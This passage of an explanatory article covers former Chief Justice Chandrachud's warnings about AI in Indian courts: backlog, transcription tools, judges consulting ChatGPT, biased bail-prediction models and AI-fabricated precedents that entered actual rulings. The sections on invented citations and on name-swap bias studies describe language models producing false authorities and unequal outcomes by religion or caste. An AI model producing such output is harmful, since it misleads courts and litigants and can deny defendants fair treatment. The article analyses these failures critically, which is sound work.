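# D. Y. Chandrachud on AI in the courts: bias, fabricated output and due process

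## The 2024 address to Indian and Singaporean judges

As the 50th Chief Justice of India (CJI), Dhananjaya Y. Chandrachud headed the country's Supreme Court and judiciary from November 2022 to November 2024. While in office, he introduced automatic transcription in the Supreme Court and promoted hearings that lawyers can join by video. He has warned, both as CJI and in retirement, that AI in the courts can reproduce discrimination, obscure how a result was reached, invent legal authorities and deprive people of a judge's reasoned decision.

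A few terms recur in those warnings. A language model is an AI system, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next. A hallucination is false or misleading output that an AI system presents as fact. Lawyers have particular reason to fear hallucinations that are fabricated precedents, meaning court decisions that do not exist or invented passages attributed to real ones. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule or system that appears neutral disproportionately harms a particular group. A black box is a system whose users or developers cannot see how it works inside, so they cannot tell why it gave a result. A probability score is a number, calculated from data about other people, that estimates how likely someone is to do something, such as miss trial or reoffend. Due process requires the state to follow a fair procedure before it takes away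 a person's liberty or rights. A reasoned decision states the judge's own grounds, so that the parties can understand the ruling and a higher court can review it.

### Backlog and routine work

Chandrachud wants AI in the courts because Indian judges have too many cases and spend too much of their day on clerical work. Speaking in New Delhi on 28 November 2026, he cited about 56.4 million pending cases, 15 judges per million people and an average load of about 2,200 cases per district judge, according to Jagran's *एआई को सौंपें कोर्ट के 'नीरस' काम* (2026), a report in Hindi. The first figure, from the law minister's written reply to Parliament that July, covers every court from the Supreme Court down to the subordinate ones, according to The New Indian Express' *More than 96,000 cases pending in SC* (2026). The other two match the India Justice Report of 2025, which ranks Indian states on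 how they deliver justice. ThePrint's *Only 15 judges per million population in the country* (2025) counts 21,285 judges for 1.4 billion people, against the 50 per million that India's Law Commission recommended in 1987. Hiring alone would not clear the backlog quickly, since even at the recommended strength of about 70,000 judges, each would have roughly 800 of today's pending cases.

In the same speech, he called it a tragedy that judges spend their time on "work which should least occupy their time". According to Prokerala's *AI best suited for routine court work, not deciding cases* (2026), he would have AI handle transcription, translation, listing (deciding which case comes up when) and the checking of filings for procedural defects. He thinks courts benefit most from AI when they put it to "the boring" use, and that problems begin when people use it for something more interesting.

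The figures are stronger evidence that the problem exists than that the proposed remedy would work. In his reply to Parliament, the minister attributed the backlog to complicated facts, the nature of the evidence and a lack of cooperation from lawyers, investigators, witnesses and litigants. A translation tool does little to address most of these causes.

Indian courts already have AI tools for at least three of the four tasks, but press reports of Chandrachud's 2024 speech confuse two of them. In a passage carried by Business Insider India, he describes live transcription services that use the Supreme Court Vidhik Anuvaad Software (SUVAS) to translate proceedings into 18 regional languages and Hindi. SUVAS translates written documents, such as orders and judgments, while a separate tool called TERES transcribes courtroom speech. Sundaresh Menon, the Chief Justice of Singapore, distinguished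 the two at the same conference, crediting SUVAS with translation between English and 11 Indian languages and TERES with live transcription (Menon (2024), in *Judicial Responsibility in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). The number of languages has probably grown since. The Singaporean judge Aidan Xu told Indian judges in April 2026 that SUVAS had translated over 31,000 Supreme Court judgments into 18 languages (Xu (2026), in *Technology in the Singapore Judiciary*).

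Chandrachud helped bring the transcription tool TERES to the Supreme Court. In *India’s Supreme Court tests using AI to transcribe hearings*, Mohan (2023) recounts that a co-founder of the company approached him between speeches at an arbitration conference in Delhi, and that his office asked for a trial in the court within two days. The tool first ran on 21 February 2023, in a constitutional case from the state of Maharashtra. Chandrachud asked counsel not to talk over one another so that the software could pick up their words. Human transcribers watched the video feed and corrected the draft before the court published it five to six hours later. He asks for the same human check on translation, and in 2026 he called a translation that no human has reviewed a mere "rumour" of the judgment.

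Trial courts have since gone further than the Supreme Court's experiment. Kerala's High Court told its subordinate courts to record witness depositions with another transcription tool, Adalat AI, from 1 November 2025, according to Global Voices' *When the judge meets the algorithm*. According to Xu, the tool was in thousands of Indian courtrooms by the following April. He also singled out the Supreme Court's work with IIT Madras, an engineering institute, on software that finds defects in filings before the registry accepts them, which Singapore had not tried.

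### The conference in New Delhi

Chandrachud had set out the larger argument on 13 April 2024, while still CJI, at the first Singapore-India Conference on Technology, a two-day meeting in New Delhi that he and Menon had proposed. According to the Supreme Court of Singapore (2024), it brought together judges from both countries and outside specialists such as Richard Susskind, who has long written about the future of legal services. The Supreme Court of India (2024) announced AI as the conference's main subject. The two judiciaries were already drawing closer. In 2023, Chandrachud had told a South Asian conference of UNCITRAL (2023), the United Nations commission on trade law, that India and Singapore had just signed a memorandum on judicial education and research.

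Reporters disagreed about what kind of speech Chandrachud gave. The fullest account, Bawa's *Use Of AI In Court Adjudication Presents Both Opportunities & Challenges* (2024) for the legal news site LiveLaw, calls it a welcome address. ANI's *CJI DY Chandrachud advocates for ethical AI integration in legal research* (2024) calls it a keynote. LiveLaw's label is better, because the Singapore judiciary lists Menon's speech as the keynote and Menon referred to Chandrachud's "opening remarks".

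Chandrachud began by praising Singapore's online dispute resolution and electronic filing, and India's e-Courts project, which aims to computerise court processes and digitise case records. He said AI had become a "game-changer" in legal research, a remark that also appears in Business Standard's *AI in modern processes raises complex ethical, legal considerations*. Turning to the risks, he mentioned a New York lawyer who had filed invented decisions, and attributed indirect discrimination to poor training data and black-box processing. He called facial recognition a prime example of high-risk AI because it is intrusive and open to misuse. He still closed by urging the profession to move forward, saying that "the era of maintaining the status quo is behind us."

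### Two judges who asked ChatGPT

Chandrachud told the conference, "We cannot avoid the question of using AI in court adjudication" (Saxena, 2024, *CJI DY Chandrachud Advocates for Ethical AI Integration in Legal Research*). He meant that judges had already started using it, and he cited two cases from outside his own court.

In 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Colombia, was deciding an insurance dispute about an autistic child. He asked ChatGPT whether an autistic minor should be exempt from paying fees for therapies, and included the conversation in his judgment. According to Chandrachud, Padilla ruled "based on this exchange" that Colombian law exempts such a child. Padilla also made clear that AI does not replace a judge's independent thinking.

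Those two statements are hard to reconcile, because Padilla had asked the chatbot the point of law that he went on to decide. Chandrachud's summary does not make clear whether Padilla adopted the chatbot's answer or had already found the answer in the statutes, in which case the exchange did not affect his decision. Padilla did at least publish the conversation, so the parties could see that he had consulted a chatbot and how it had answered.

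The Indian case, *Jaswinder Singh v. State of Punjab*, came before the Punjab and Haryana High Court. The judge refused bail to a petitioner accused of involvement in a brutal fatal assault, and asked ChatGPT for a wider view of how courts approach bail when cruelty is a factor. Bawa and Saxena both report why the judge asked, but not what the chatbot replied. Chandrachud added that the High Court did not consider the reply when it assessed the merits.

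That makes it the milder of the two, though the disclaimer is hard to test. The judge asked about cruelty and bail while deciding a bail petition in which cruelty was alleged. A judge can sincerely disclaim reliance on an answer and still be influenced by it. Menon warned the same conference about automation bias, the tendency to treat a machine's output as authoritative because it looks objective.

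Menon's published text also cites a more reassuring example from a third judge, Colin Birss of the English Court of Appeal. Birss had ChatGPT summarise an area of law that he knew well and put the summary in a judgment. He could do so because he "knew the answer and could recognise as being acceptable" what ChatGPT produced. Chandrachud's accounts of his two cases don't mention either judge checking the output against prior knowledge of the law. In 2024 Chandrachud called Padilla's decision "groundbreaking". By November 2026 he was insisting that "the decision and the reasons for it must belong to the judge", and Padilla's ruling meets that standard only if Padilla had worked out the law himself.

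### Two tiers of legal help

Chandrachud also worried in 2024 that AI could widen the gap in access to justice. The poor might end up with "inferior AI-driven assistance", he said, while rich clients and large firms put legal AI to full use. He quoted the American abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who warned that everyone is in danger when one class comes to see society as a conspiracy against it.

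He then offered a counterargument, citing the Harvard law professor David Wilkins's observation that technology also disrupts established power. Streaming services such as Spotify and Apple Music weakened the old record labels and let musicians without connections find an audience. Chandrachud compared this to hybrid hearings, which some participants attend by video. A lawyer anywhere in India can now argue before the Supreme Court without paying to travel to Delhi.

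This only partly answers the fear, which was about the quality of help that poor people will get from AI. Video hearings open a closed market to lawyers outside the capital, and some of the saving may reach their clients, but a video link is not AI, and a wider choice of lawyers doesn't help people who cannot afford one.

Menon's reply was stronger because he compared AI help with what people have now. He cited a 2019 estimate by the World Justice Project, a research organisation, that 5.1 billion people, two-thirds of humanity, had unmet legal needs. He argued that there will never be enough lawyers and judges to serve them all, and that many of their problems are simple, such as a quarrel with a neighbour over noise. The Singapore courts were already working with Harvey, a legal technology company, on tools for people who represent themselves. India's low spending on legal aid also supports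 Menon's argument. In his 2026 speech, Chandrachud put it at 6.46 rupees per person a year, less than the price of a cup of tea.

Still, Menon defends a second tier as better than nothing but does not show that one won't form. Bad help can also be worse than none if a litigant without a lawyer relies on an invented rule and loses a claim. Both chief justices were making forecasts. Menon's statistics measure the existing gap in access but do not yet measure AI's effect on it. Chandrachud was still concerned about access in November 2026, when he announced five tests for courtroom AI. One is that the technology must reach people without digital access, according to Jha in *Bail can't be based on probability scores*.

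### Remedies and the duties of judges

In 2024 he proposed addressing the risks through auditing, training and international cooperation. Without "robust auditing mechanisms", he said, hallucinations could lead to improper advice and, in extreme cases, to miscarriages of justice. Training would teach legal professionals to recognise bias and keep to ethical standards when they use AI. On cooperation, he pointed to Europe, where the European Commission had proposed rules for high-risk AI and the Council of Europe was drafting a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

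Neither Bawa nor Business Standard reports who would do the auditing or what standard a tool must meet. Auditing also suits some faults better than others. An auditor can run a thousand queries to measure how often a research tool invents a case, but a judge must still look up each citation.

Menon was concerned that AI would spread untruths and make parts of a decision opaque, and that judges would be tempted to give up the human side of their work. He set out duties to address each danger. He said judges must know their tools well enough to notice errors, and must be able to explain what part a tool played in a decision, since otherwise nobody can hold them to account for it. They should spend the time AI saves on finding and organising material on work that needs a person, such as listening to the parties with empathy, weighing considerations that share no common scale, or choosing between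 two plausible readings of the law. He quoted James Allsop, a former Chief Justice of the Federal Court of Australia, who described the danger as "the human becoming the machine".

Menon conceded that most judges lack the technical training to question these tools properly, which makes the duty to explain them demanding. He therefore also wanted courts to issue written guidance, and pointed to the guidelines that the New Zealand and British judiciaries had published in December 2023.

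The two speeches differ in practice in a case like Padilla's. Even if a court audited its software, trained its staff and signed every convention, a judge could still put his name to reasoning that came from a chatbot. The duties Menon sets out forbid this, although they depend heavily on the judge's conscience. Chandrachud has since taken the same position: "A human being decides and signs". Kerala's policy for subordinate courts turns much of this into a rule. It bars the use of generative AI to draft judgments or predict outcomes, and advises judges to rigorously evaluate the output of permitted tools.

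## Biased data, opaque systems and indirect discrimination

Chandrachud argues that AI can discriminate without anyone intending it to. According to Bawa, he said in his 2024 address that this can happen during training, when "incomplete or inaccurate data may lead to biased outcomes", and later, while the system processes cases, often inside a black box.

In 2023, Chandrachud told graduating students at IIT Madras that AI could "perpetuate and amplify discrimination". His example, reported in Deccan Herald's *Technology shouldn't create fear in the minds of users*, was recruitment software. Firms had trained it on the profiles of successful employees, most of whom were men for gender-related reasons, and it then favoured male applicants.

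The recruitment example goes further than the wording he used a year later. The firms' records may have been complete and correct, since most of the successful employees were men. The problem was treating past success as a measure of merit. A court could likewise correct every error in its old records and still train a biased tool on them.

The second stage is less convincing as a separate cause. Software discriminates in processing when it relies on something that stands in for a group, such as a surname or a neighbourhood, and it can do that even when its workings are fully visible. Opacity alone does not make a system treat anyone worse, but it keeps people from noticing the fault and correcting it.

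### The Roma schools case

Chandrachud took his legal model from *D.H. and Others v. Czech Republic*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in November 2007. Czech authorities used tests of intellectual ability to decide which children to place in special schools for the mentally disabled. The tests looked neutral but did not suit the language and culture of Roma children. In Ostrava in 1999, Roma made up 56% of special-school pupils but only 2.26% of primary-school pupils, according to the case report *D.H. and Others v. Czech Republic* (2008). Open Society Justice Initiative's *Litigation Briefing* (2009) reports that a Roma child there was 27 times more likely than other children to be placed in a special school.

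The court ruled against the Czech state by 13 votes to four, according to Romea's *Grand Chamber Judgment D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic*. The families did not have to prove that any teacher or official was prejudiced. Once applicants establish a presumption that a practice has a discriminatory effect, the state must show that it does not discriminate, under the principles listed in the European Roma Rights Centre's *D.H. and Others v the Czech Republic*. Nobody can waive the right to be free of racial discrimination, so the parents' consent to the placements was no defence.

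This reasoning applies well to software. Suppose a court used a program to sort bail applications and gave it no information about religion. If the program recommended refusal for Muslims far more often than for Hindus in similar cases, a claimant could rely on that difference without seeing the code. The state would then have to justify the difference, and would struggle if its developers could not explain the results.

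The claimant would still need the figures. In Ostrava, the European Roma Rights Centre collected them. An accused person in an Indian trial court rarely has such help, and India's online case records do not include a defendant's religion or caste.

### The Indian test

Chandrachud did much to shape India's law on indirect discrimination. In *Lt. Col. Nitisha & Ors. v. Union of India & Ors*, Chandrachud (2021) ruled for women officers whom the Army had refused permanent commissions, which let an officer serve until retirement. The Army had assessed them partly on annual reports written when most women could not get such commissions, so their superiors had little reason to grade them carefully. Old court and police records can be misleading in the same way when used to train software.

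According to LiveLaw's *Lt. Col. Nitisha vs Union of India*, Chandrachud distinguished intention from effect, and the acts of individuals from the impersonal workings of institutions. He adopted a two-step test from *Fraser*, a Canadian Supreme Court case. A judge first asks whether a measure disproportionately affects a particular group, and then whether it reinforces, perpetuates or worsens that group's disadvantage. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Court recognises indirect discrimination, strikes down Army's gender discriminatory promotion practices*, the judge must also check whether the measure is necessary for successful job performance and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

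Claimants may use statistics to prove indirect discrimination but do not have to. In a passage reproduced by LawStreet Journal, the judgment cites a European case about Roma-only classes, involving fifteen Croatians of Roma origin, and holds that a lack of figures cannot be the sole ground for rejecting a claim. That helps litigants who can't obtain data on outcomes. Without such data, though, it is hard to see how they could show that a program discriminates when it writes no reasons and cannot be cross-examined.

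The test came from an employment dispute, so a judge applying it to court software would presumably replace job performance with some legitimate purpose of the court. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) applies *Nitisha* to software that predicts reoffending, and adds caste to the groups whose treatment an Indian court should compare. *Indirect discrimination and substantive equality in Nitisha*, a peer-reviewed note, welcomes the ruling's outcome but argues that parts of the reasoning hinder the kind of equality the court wanted.

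### Hiring and facial recognition

In 2024 Chandrachud again used hiring as an example, this time of the black-box problem. He said developers may not know why an automated system favoured some candidates over others, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. *Nitisha* may not help a rejected applicant, however, because it rests on Articles 14 and 15(1) of the Constitution, which bind the state but not private firms. In *Supreme Court AI rules*, Sahdev (2026) complains of a similar gap. The Supreme Court's draft regulations of June 2026 would keep black-box risk scores out of the courts, while companies continue to use opaque software to filter résumés and reject applications for small loans.

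Chandrachud's facial recognition example has more to do with privacy than with discrimination. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, police used the technology to identify a man who had protested peacefully, and a Russian court convicted him. The European Court of Human Rights called this use deeply intrusive and said strict rules must prevent misuse. The software had identified the man correctly, and his complaint did not depend on his belonging to any group.

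Facial recognition could still discriminate indirectly, such as by misidentifying members of one community more often or if police pointed their cameras mainly at one community. Chandrachud's reported remarks include no evidence of either. Police in India already use facial recognition and predictive policing, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *India AI Justice Atlas*.

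### Predictive policing

Policing fits the argument best of the applications he discusses. LawChakra's *Using AI Policing May Create Systemic Biases In Criminal Justice System* reports his warning that algorithms trained on biased crime data may keep identifying the same neighbourhoods as "high-risk", leading police to watch marginalised communities even more closely. He was giving a keynote at the National Law School of India University in Bengaluru on 28 July 2024. That date is inferred from The Hindu, which reports that he spoke on a Sunday, and Oxford Human Rights Hub's *11th Annual Conference 2024 of the Berkeley Center* (2023), which gives the conference dates as 26 to 28 July.

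In an invented example, two areas each have 100 offences in a year, but police detect 40 in the first and 20 in the second because they patrol the first more heavily. A program trained on these records rates the first area as twice as dangerous, so police send it twice as many patrols. If detections are proportional to patrols, police will again record about 40 and 20 offences the next year. The forecast will look accurate when checked against those records, although both areas have the same amount of crime.

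In this example the gap persists without growing, but it would widen if the police sent every patrol to the area with the higher score. The effect should be weaker for crimes that victims report themselves, such as car theft, than for drug offences, which police mostly find by looking. To discover the mistake, somebody would need a measure of crime that doesn't depend on patrols, such as a survey of residents.

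India's history gives him reason to worry about police records in particular. In the same keynote he named the Criminal Tribes Act of 1871 among the laws that had since been replaced by better ones. The colonial government used the Act to brand whole communities as criminal. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argues that police records still often label people "habitual" criminals because of colonial ideas about caste, and that digitising the records hides where the labels came from.

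Muslims are about 14.2% of India's population but 18.7% of its undertrial prisoners, who are in jail but not yet convicted. Dalits, whose castes were once treated as "untouchable", are 16.6% of the population and about 21% of undertrial prisoners. Pandit and Zaffar (2026) warn in *Inside India's courts, AI's growing role sparks concern* that a predictive system may learn to treat such disparities as signs of risk. The figures alone can't show how much of the gap comes from policing, poverty or the courts.

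### Evidence from Indian courts

Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?*, tested whether a model trained on bail cases would learn to treat Hindu and Muslim names differently. They drew 10,000 cases from a collection of Hindi court documents from Uttar Pradesh and reduced each to five keywords and two crime categories. They used this data to train a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, to predict whether the applicant got bail. They then swapped Hindu names for Muslim ones, and Muslim names for Hindu ones, and changed nothing else.

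A fair model would have given the same answer either way, but the predicted probability of refusal differed by 0.237 overall. The gap was small for drugs (0.054) and murder (0.071) but large for dowry cases (0.38) and theft (0.48). The group it disadvantaged also varied. In nine of eleven murder cases where the model had predicted refusal, Hindu names changed the prediction to bail more often than Muslim names did. In three dowry cases where it had predicted bail, Hindu names more often changed the prediction to refusal.

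The result supports what Chandrachud says about training data. It also shows that a transparent model can be biased, since the researchers chose a decision tree so that people could read it. The result does not show that judges in Uttar Pradesh are biased, as Girhepuje and colleagues stress. They suggest that the model may have skewed because it was trained on more cases with Hindu defendants. The model was also crude by current standards, because a name could affect the prediction only if it was among a case's five keywords.

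The largest study of bias among the judges themselves is fairly reassuring. Ash, Asher and colleagues (2023), in *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary*, examined over 5 million criminal cases from 2010 to 2018 and inferred people's gender and religion from their names. Court rules make the assignment of judges close to random, so the researchers could compare similar defendants who faced the same charge in the same court and month but came before judges of different genders or religions.

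On average, sharing a judge's gender, religion or surname did not improve a defendant's chance of acquittal. The data ruled out an effect above 0.6 percentage points, whereas similar studies in other countries have routinely found effects of 5 to 20 percentage points. In the published version, Ash, Asher and colleagues (2025) still reported one exception, which was that judges somewhat favoured defendants who shared a rare surname with them, a rough sign of shared caste.

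This design cannot detect a prejudice that all judges share. If Hindu and Muslim judges were equally harsh on Muslims, the comparison would show no difference between them. The study also covers only what happens after the police have made arrests and filed charges. A model trained on the same records could therefore absorb bias that the study could not measure.

Yoresh and Zou (2026), in *The Lifecycle of Judicial Bias*, reanalysed the same data and found large differences between judges that the average hides. They ranked judges by how much they favoured defendants of their own religion. Within a single court, moving from a judge at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th raised such a defendant's relative chance of acquittal by 7.5 percentage points, or 45% of the average acquittal rate. Early experience on the bench seems to affect this bias. Judges exposed to Hindu-Muslim riots in their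 first five years of service acquitted defendants of their own religion 17.5% more often, but those who had worked alongside colleagues of another religion in those years showed no such effect.

Training a model on rulings by thousands of judges might average out their opposite leanings, but a model that can tell judges apart may learn their habits instead of the law. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes this problem in research on asylum rulings, where models predicted outcomes accurately but relied more on the judge's identity and the hearing date than on the grounds for asylum.

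Individual courts can also differ from the national average. *Islamophobia in the Justice System and Judicial Mitigation in Bihar, India* (Bhupatiraju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers the Patna High Court from 2009 to 2019. Cases in which both the petitioner and the lawyer were Muslim were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed than all others, although the gap appeared to disappear before high-caste Hindu judges. Software trained on that court's rulings could learn to treat a Muslim lawyer's name as a sign of a weak case.

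Developers have also built larger bail models. In *IBPS*, Srivastava, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 150,430 High Court bail judgments, with details such as age, health, criminal history and time in custody. They report strong accuracy and say the system can promote procedural fairness. But they measure accuracy as agreement with past rulings and legal experts, and a model can match both while treating communities unequally. Chandrachud said in Bengaluru that trial judges were "playing safe" and refusing bail to people who should get it, and a model that reproduced those refusals would score well on agreement with past rulings.

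Basu, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Judging by Appearances?*, considered future software that could also see the defendant's face. They paired the facts of Indian bail cases with photographs of prisoners in Illinois and asked four models to decide bail. All four did poorly, and on average they were highly confident in about 68% of their wrongful refusals, where "wrongful" meant only that the real judge had granted bail. The models did substantially better after they were shown similar past cases and trained further. Because the faces had no connection with the cases, the experiment provides little evidence of how the models would treat Indian defendants of different castes or religions.

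*FairI Tales* (2025) reports that language models consistently judged Dalit identities negatively and higher castes such as Brahmins positively in everyday Indian scenarios. None of these studies examined a tool that Indian courts use to decide cases. They make Chandrachud's warning credible, but they don't yet show that such a tool has harmed a defendant.

### The comparison with human judges

Human judges are also biased, and their reasoning is hard to discern, so it is fair to ask why software should meet a higher standard. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites findings that more attractive defendants have received less severe outcomes and that a temperature rise of 10°F reduced favourable decisions by 6.55%.

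In a recent example from India, courts in the state of Odisha granted bail to anti-mining protesters on conditions such as cleaning a police station every morning for two months. Everyone affected was Dalit or Adivasi (indigenous). The Supreme Court voided the conditions as "reflective of caste based bias", according to The Leaflet's *‘Casts serious aspersion that Odisha’s judiciary is afflicted by caste-based bias’* (2026).

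An auditor can test a program for religious bias by giving it the same case twice, once with a Hindu name and once with a Muslim one, and can repeat this thousands of times. The same test wouldn't work on a judge, who would notice the repetition. It works even on a program whose inner workings are hidden, because the auditor needs only the inputs and the answers. Chandrachud's complaint about opacity is therefore weaker where outsiders can run such tests.

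Name-swapping misses some bias, though. The policing program in the invented example would pass because it doesn't use names, and so would a bail tool that relied on arrest records from over-patrolled areas. Auditors would also have to compare results across communities and ask where the data came from. Chandrachud recommended something close to this in Bengaluru when he called for scrutiny of data origins and algorithmic transparency.

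Scale makes it harder to compare biased judges with biased programs. The Odisha protesters' conditions came from at least eight orders, seven of them by two district judges. The Supreme Court could read those orders and strike the conditions out. A biased program used in every trial court would repeat its error across the country, with no other judge who might decide differently. But it would also end the lottery of judge assignment that Yoresh and Zou measured, and a single correction could reach every court at once.

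The objection therefore shows that the possibility of bias alone does not justify banning court software, but it gives courts no reason to trust a tool that nobody has audited. *D.H.* suggests that a state that wants to use such a tool should produce the results for each community, which is sensible because a defendant in jail cannot collect them.

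## Invented judgments in court papers and rulings

In 2024 Chandrachud warned that hallucinations could cause miscarriages of justice. The New York case he had in mind was probably *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against a Colombian airline, although Bawa does not name it. Pandit and Zaffar recount that two lawyers filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases. When the court asked for copies, the passenger's lawyers submitted opinions that ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined them $5,000.

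No miscarriage of justice followed, because the airline's lawyers had good reason to look up the cases and did so before the judge relied on them. The two Indian cases that Chandrachud cited in November 2026 are more worrying, because the invented decisions appeared in the rulings themselves.

### Why a language model invents cases

An Indian legal citation typically gives the names of two parties, a year, a volume number, the abbreviation SCC (for the law reports *Supreme Court Cases*) and a page number. A language model was trained on so many citations that it can easily write new ones in the same form. When a user asks for a precedent on loan guarantees, the model produces the sort of names, numbers and legal phrasing that tend to appear together in such cases. If a famous case fits, the model can probably cite it correctly because the case appeared often in its training data. Otherwise,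 it may cite a case that doesn't exist, and it can't check unless its developers have connected it to a database.

Surya Kant, the current Chief Justice of India, warned a week before Chandrachud's speech that a fluent and convincing answer from AI may not be accurate, according to Hindustan Times' *Ban on AI neither practicable nor wise, says CJI Surya Kant* (2026).

### The Andhra Pradesh trial court

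Jagran reports that Chandrachud mentioned a trial court in Andhra Pradesh and a tribunal, but names neither case. The first is easy to identify as *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, a land dispute in which the plaintiffs wanted an injunction. The trial court had sent a lawyer, called an Advocate Commissioner, to record the property's physical features, and the defendants objected to the resulting report. On 19 August 2025 the judge dismissed their objections, citing four decisions that did not exist. The Supreme Court of India's *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026) lists all four with full references, including "Gajanan v. Ramdas (2015) 6 SCC 223", which looks like an ordinary citation.

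The defendants went to the Andhra Pradesh High Court, which asked the judge to explain. She replied that she had used an AI tool for the first time and had cited the decisions in good faith, and she promised to be more careful. In January 2026 Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari let her order stand. He held that fake citations do not invalidate an order "when the law stated in the order and its application is correct", according to Verdictum's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Won’t Vitiate Judicial Order If Legal Reasoning Is Sound*. He also noted that the commissioner's report was only one piece of evidence and that the defendants could still challenge it at trial.

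The Supreme Court took a much harsher view on 27 February. Justices P. S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe said that a decision based on fake judgments is misconduct, "not an error in the decision making". They told the trial court not to act on the commissioner's report for the time being, and asked the Attorney General, the Solicitor General and the Bar Council of India, which regulates lawyers, to respond. Shrivastava (2026) reports in *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* that in May the justices asked the Bar Council to set up an expert committee, without making a formal order, and put the case off to 26 May.

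Shrivastava also writes that a litigant had cited the fake judgments to the trial court, but the judge's own explanation contradicts this. The difference matters because the opponent has a chance to expose a litigant's invented case before the ruling, as in *Mata*, but if the judge finds the case alone, the parties do not see it until the ruling.

### The company law tribunal

The tribunal case was probably *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank*, which the same two Supreme Court judges decided on 2 July 2026. According to Prokerala, Chandrachud said courts had encountered both non-existent judgments and invented passages attributed to genuine Supreme Court rulings. The tribunal's ruling contained both, while the Andhra Pradesh order contained only non-existent judgments.

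In the Supreme Court of India case *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026), the bank had lent money to Pan India Utilities, and another company, Essel Infraprojects, had guaranteed the loans. After Pan India defaulted, the bank asked the National Company Law Tribunal (NCLT) in Mumbai to open insolvency proceedings against Essel. The NCLT agreed on 28 August 2024. Pooja Ramesh Singh, a suspended director of Essel, appealed, arguing that a corporate reorganisation had moved Essel's liabilities to another company and that a renewed loan letter from 2017 no longer mentioned the guarantee.

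The appellate tribunal rejected her appeal in September 2025. It relied on a clause in the guarantee which said that a merger would not end it, and it repeated six Supreme Court decisions that the NCLT had cited. In the Supreme Court, her lawyer Madhavi Divan pointed out that the citations were false and probably came from AI. The judges looked up all six:

| Decision as the NCLT cited it | What the Supreme Court found |
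|---|---|
| ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate | No such citation |
| V.S. Dempo & Co. v. Reliance Communications | No such citation |
| Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India | No such citation |
| Everest Kento Cylinders v. Union of India | Correct citation, invented paragraph |
| Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty | Correct citation, invented paragraph |
| State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure | Reference belongs to a different case, and the paragraph is invented |

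The bank swore that its lawyers had not cited any of these, and that the NCLT had found them through its own research.

The Supreme Court held that a ruling that relies on even "an iota" of such material is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the material affected the result. The judges compared fabricated precedents to methyl isocyanate, the gas that leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal in 1984 and killed thousands, because nobody notices the harm until it is catastrophic. They set aside both tribunals' rulings and sent the bank's application back to the NCLT for a fresh decision, preferably within two weeks. They expressed no view on who should win, and ordered both sides to leave matters as they stood in the meantime. They also directed the Bar Council to form a committee and propose disciplinary rules for lawyers. They said a lawyer who cites an unverified fake commits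 misconduct, but they were milder about judges than in February, calling a judge's reliance on one "a serious lapse".

The Supreme Court's rule is hard to reconcile with Tilhari's. He asked whether the order was correct without the invented cases. The insolvency ruling might have survived that test, since the guarantee clause did not depend on any invented case. But there is a good argument for the Supreme Court's rule. A losing party can judge a ruling only by its reasons, and if an appeal court replaces invented reasons with sound ones, nobody has properly decided the case at first instance.

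The strict rule can also punish the wrong party. The bank had cited nothing false, yet it lost an order it had held for 22 months. Because even an iota of invented material is enough to undo a ruling, anyone who loses a case now has a reason to search it for a single bad paragraph.

The two cases show that invented law can get into a ruling and survive an appeal. Neither proves the miscarriage of justice that Chandrachud feared in 2024, because the High Court thought the Andhra Pradesh judge had the law right and the Supreme Court left the insolvency dispute open.

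### Invented passages in real judgments

A wholly invented judgment is easier to catch than an invented passage attributed to a real one. Anyone who searches a law database for the reference will find nothing or a different case. An invented passage passes that check because the judgment exists and the parties' names and page number are correct. The checker has to search the judgment for the quoted words, or read it if the ruling that cites it only paraphrases the passage.

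A third and even harder problem, which Chandrachud's reported remarks do not mention, is that a passage may be genuine but irrelevant, or a later ruling may have overturned it. Tilhari warned that AI tools cite real cases that have nothing to do with the issue and overlook important ones. Searching for a quotation will not reveal a missing precedent, so somebody has to do the research again to find it.

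In the insolvency case, however, three of the six decisions did not exist, and the appellate tribunal repeated them, evidently without looking them up, so the difficulty of the check does not explain the error.

### How common the problem is

*Hallucination-Free?* (2025), by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale, is the best-known test of AI legal research tools. In 2024 they put about 200 questions on American law to LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products that search a legal database before answering. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. This count includes answers that cited a real source for something it did not support, so it is not a rate of invented cases. AI has improved a great deal since then, and the figures are a poor guide to a tool bought in 2026 or to how such tools handle Indian law.

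Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, keeps a public database of rulings that deal with AI-fabricated material in court. It had more than 500 entries by November 2025, and the total must be higher now. The count includes only fabrications that a court noticed and wrote about. It will also rise as judges get better at spotting them, so it cannot show how fast fabrication itself is growing.

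Indian judges regard invented judgments as a widespread problem. In February 2026, a bench led by Surya Kant complained of petitions citing non-existent judgments such as "Mercy vs Mankind", according to Madhyamam's *SC flags misuse of AI by lawyers, warns against fake judgements* (2026). The following month, the Supreme Court called the spread of fake judgments a worldwide problem of epidemic proportions, according to Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents*.

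In October, creditors of hotel companies told the Supreme Court that the other side's compilation of judgments was full of judgments invented by AI. The lawyer who filed it blamed his clients. The court criticised him for that but made no finding that any particular judgment was fake, according to Thyagarajan in *Supreme Court laments lawyer blaming client for AI-generated fake judgments*. The court had planned to order exemplary costs but dropped the idea after learning that one of the appellants had died.

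### From auditing to checking every citation

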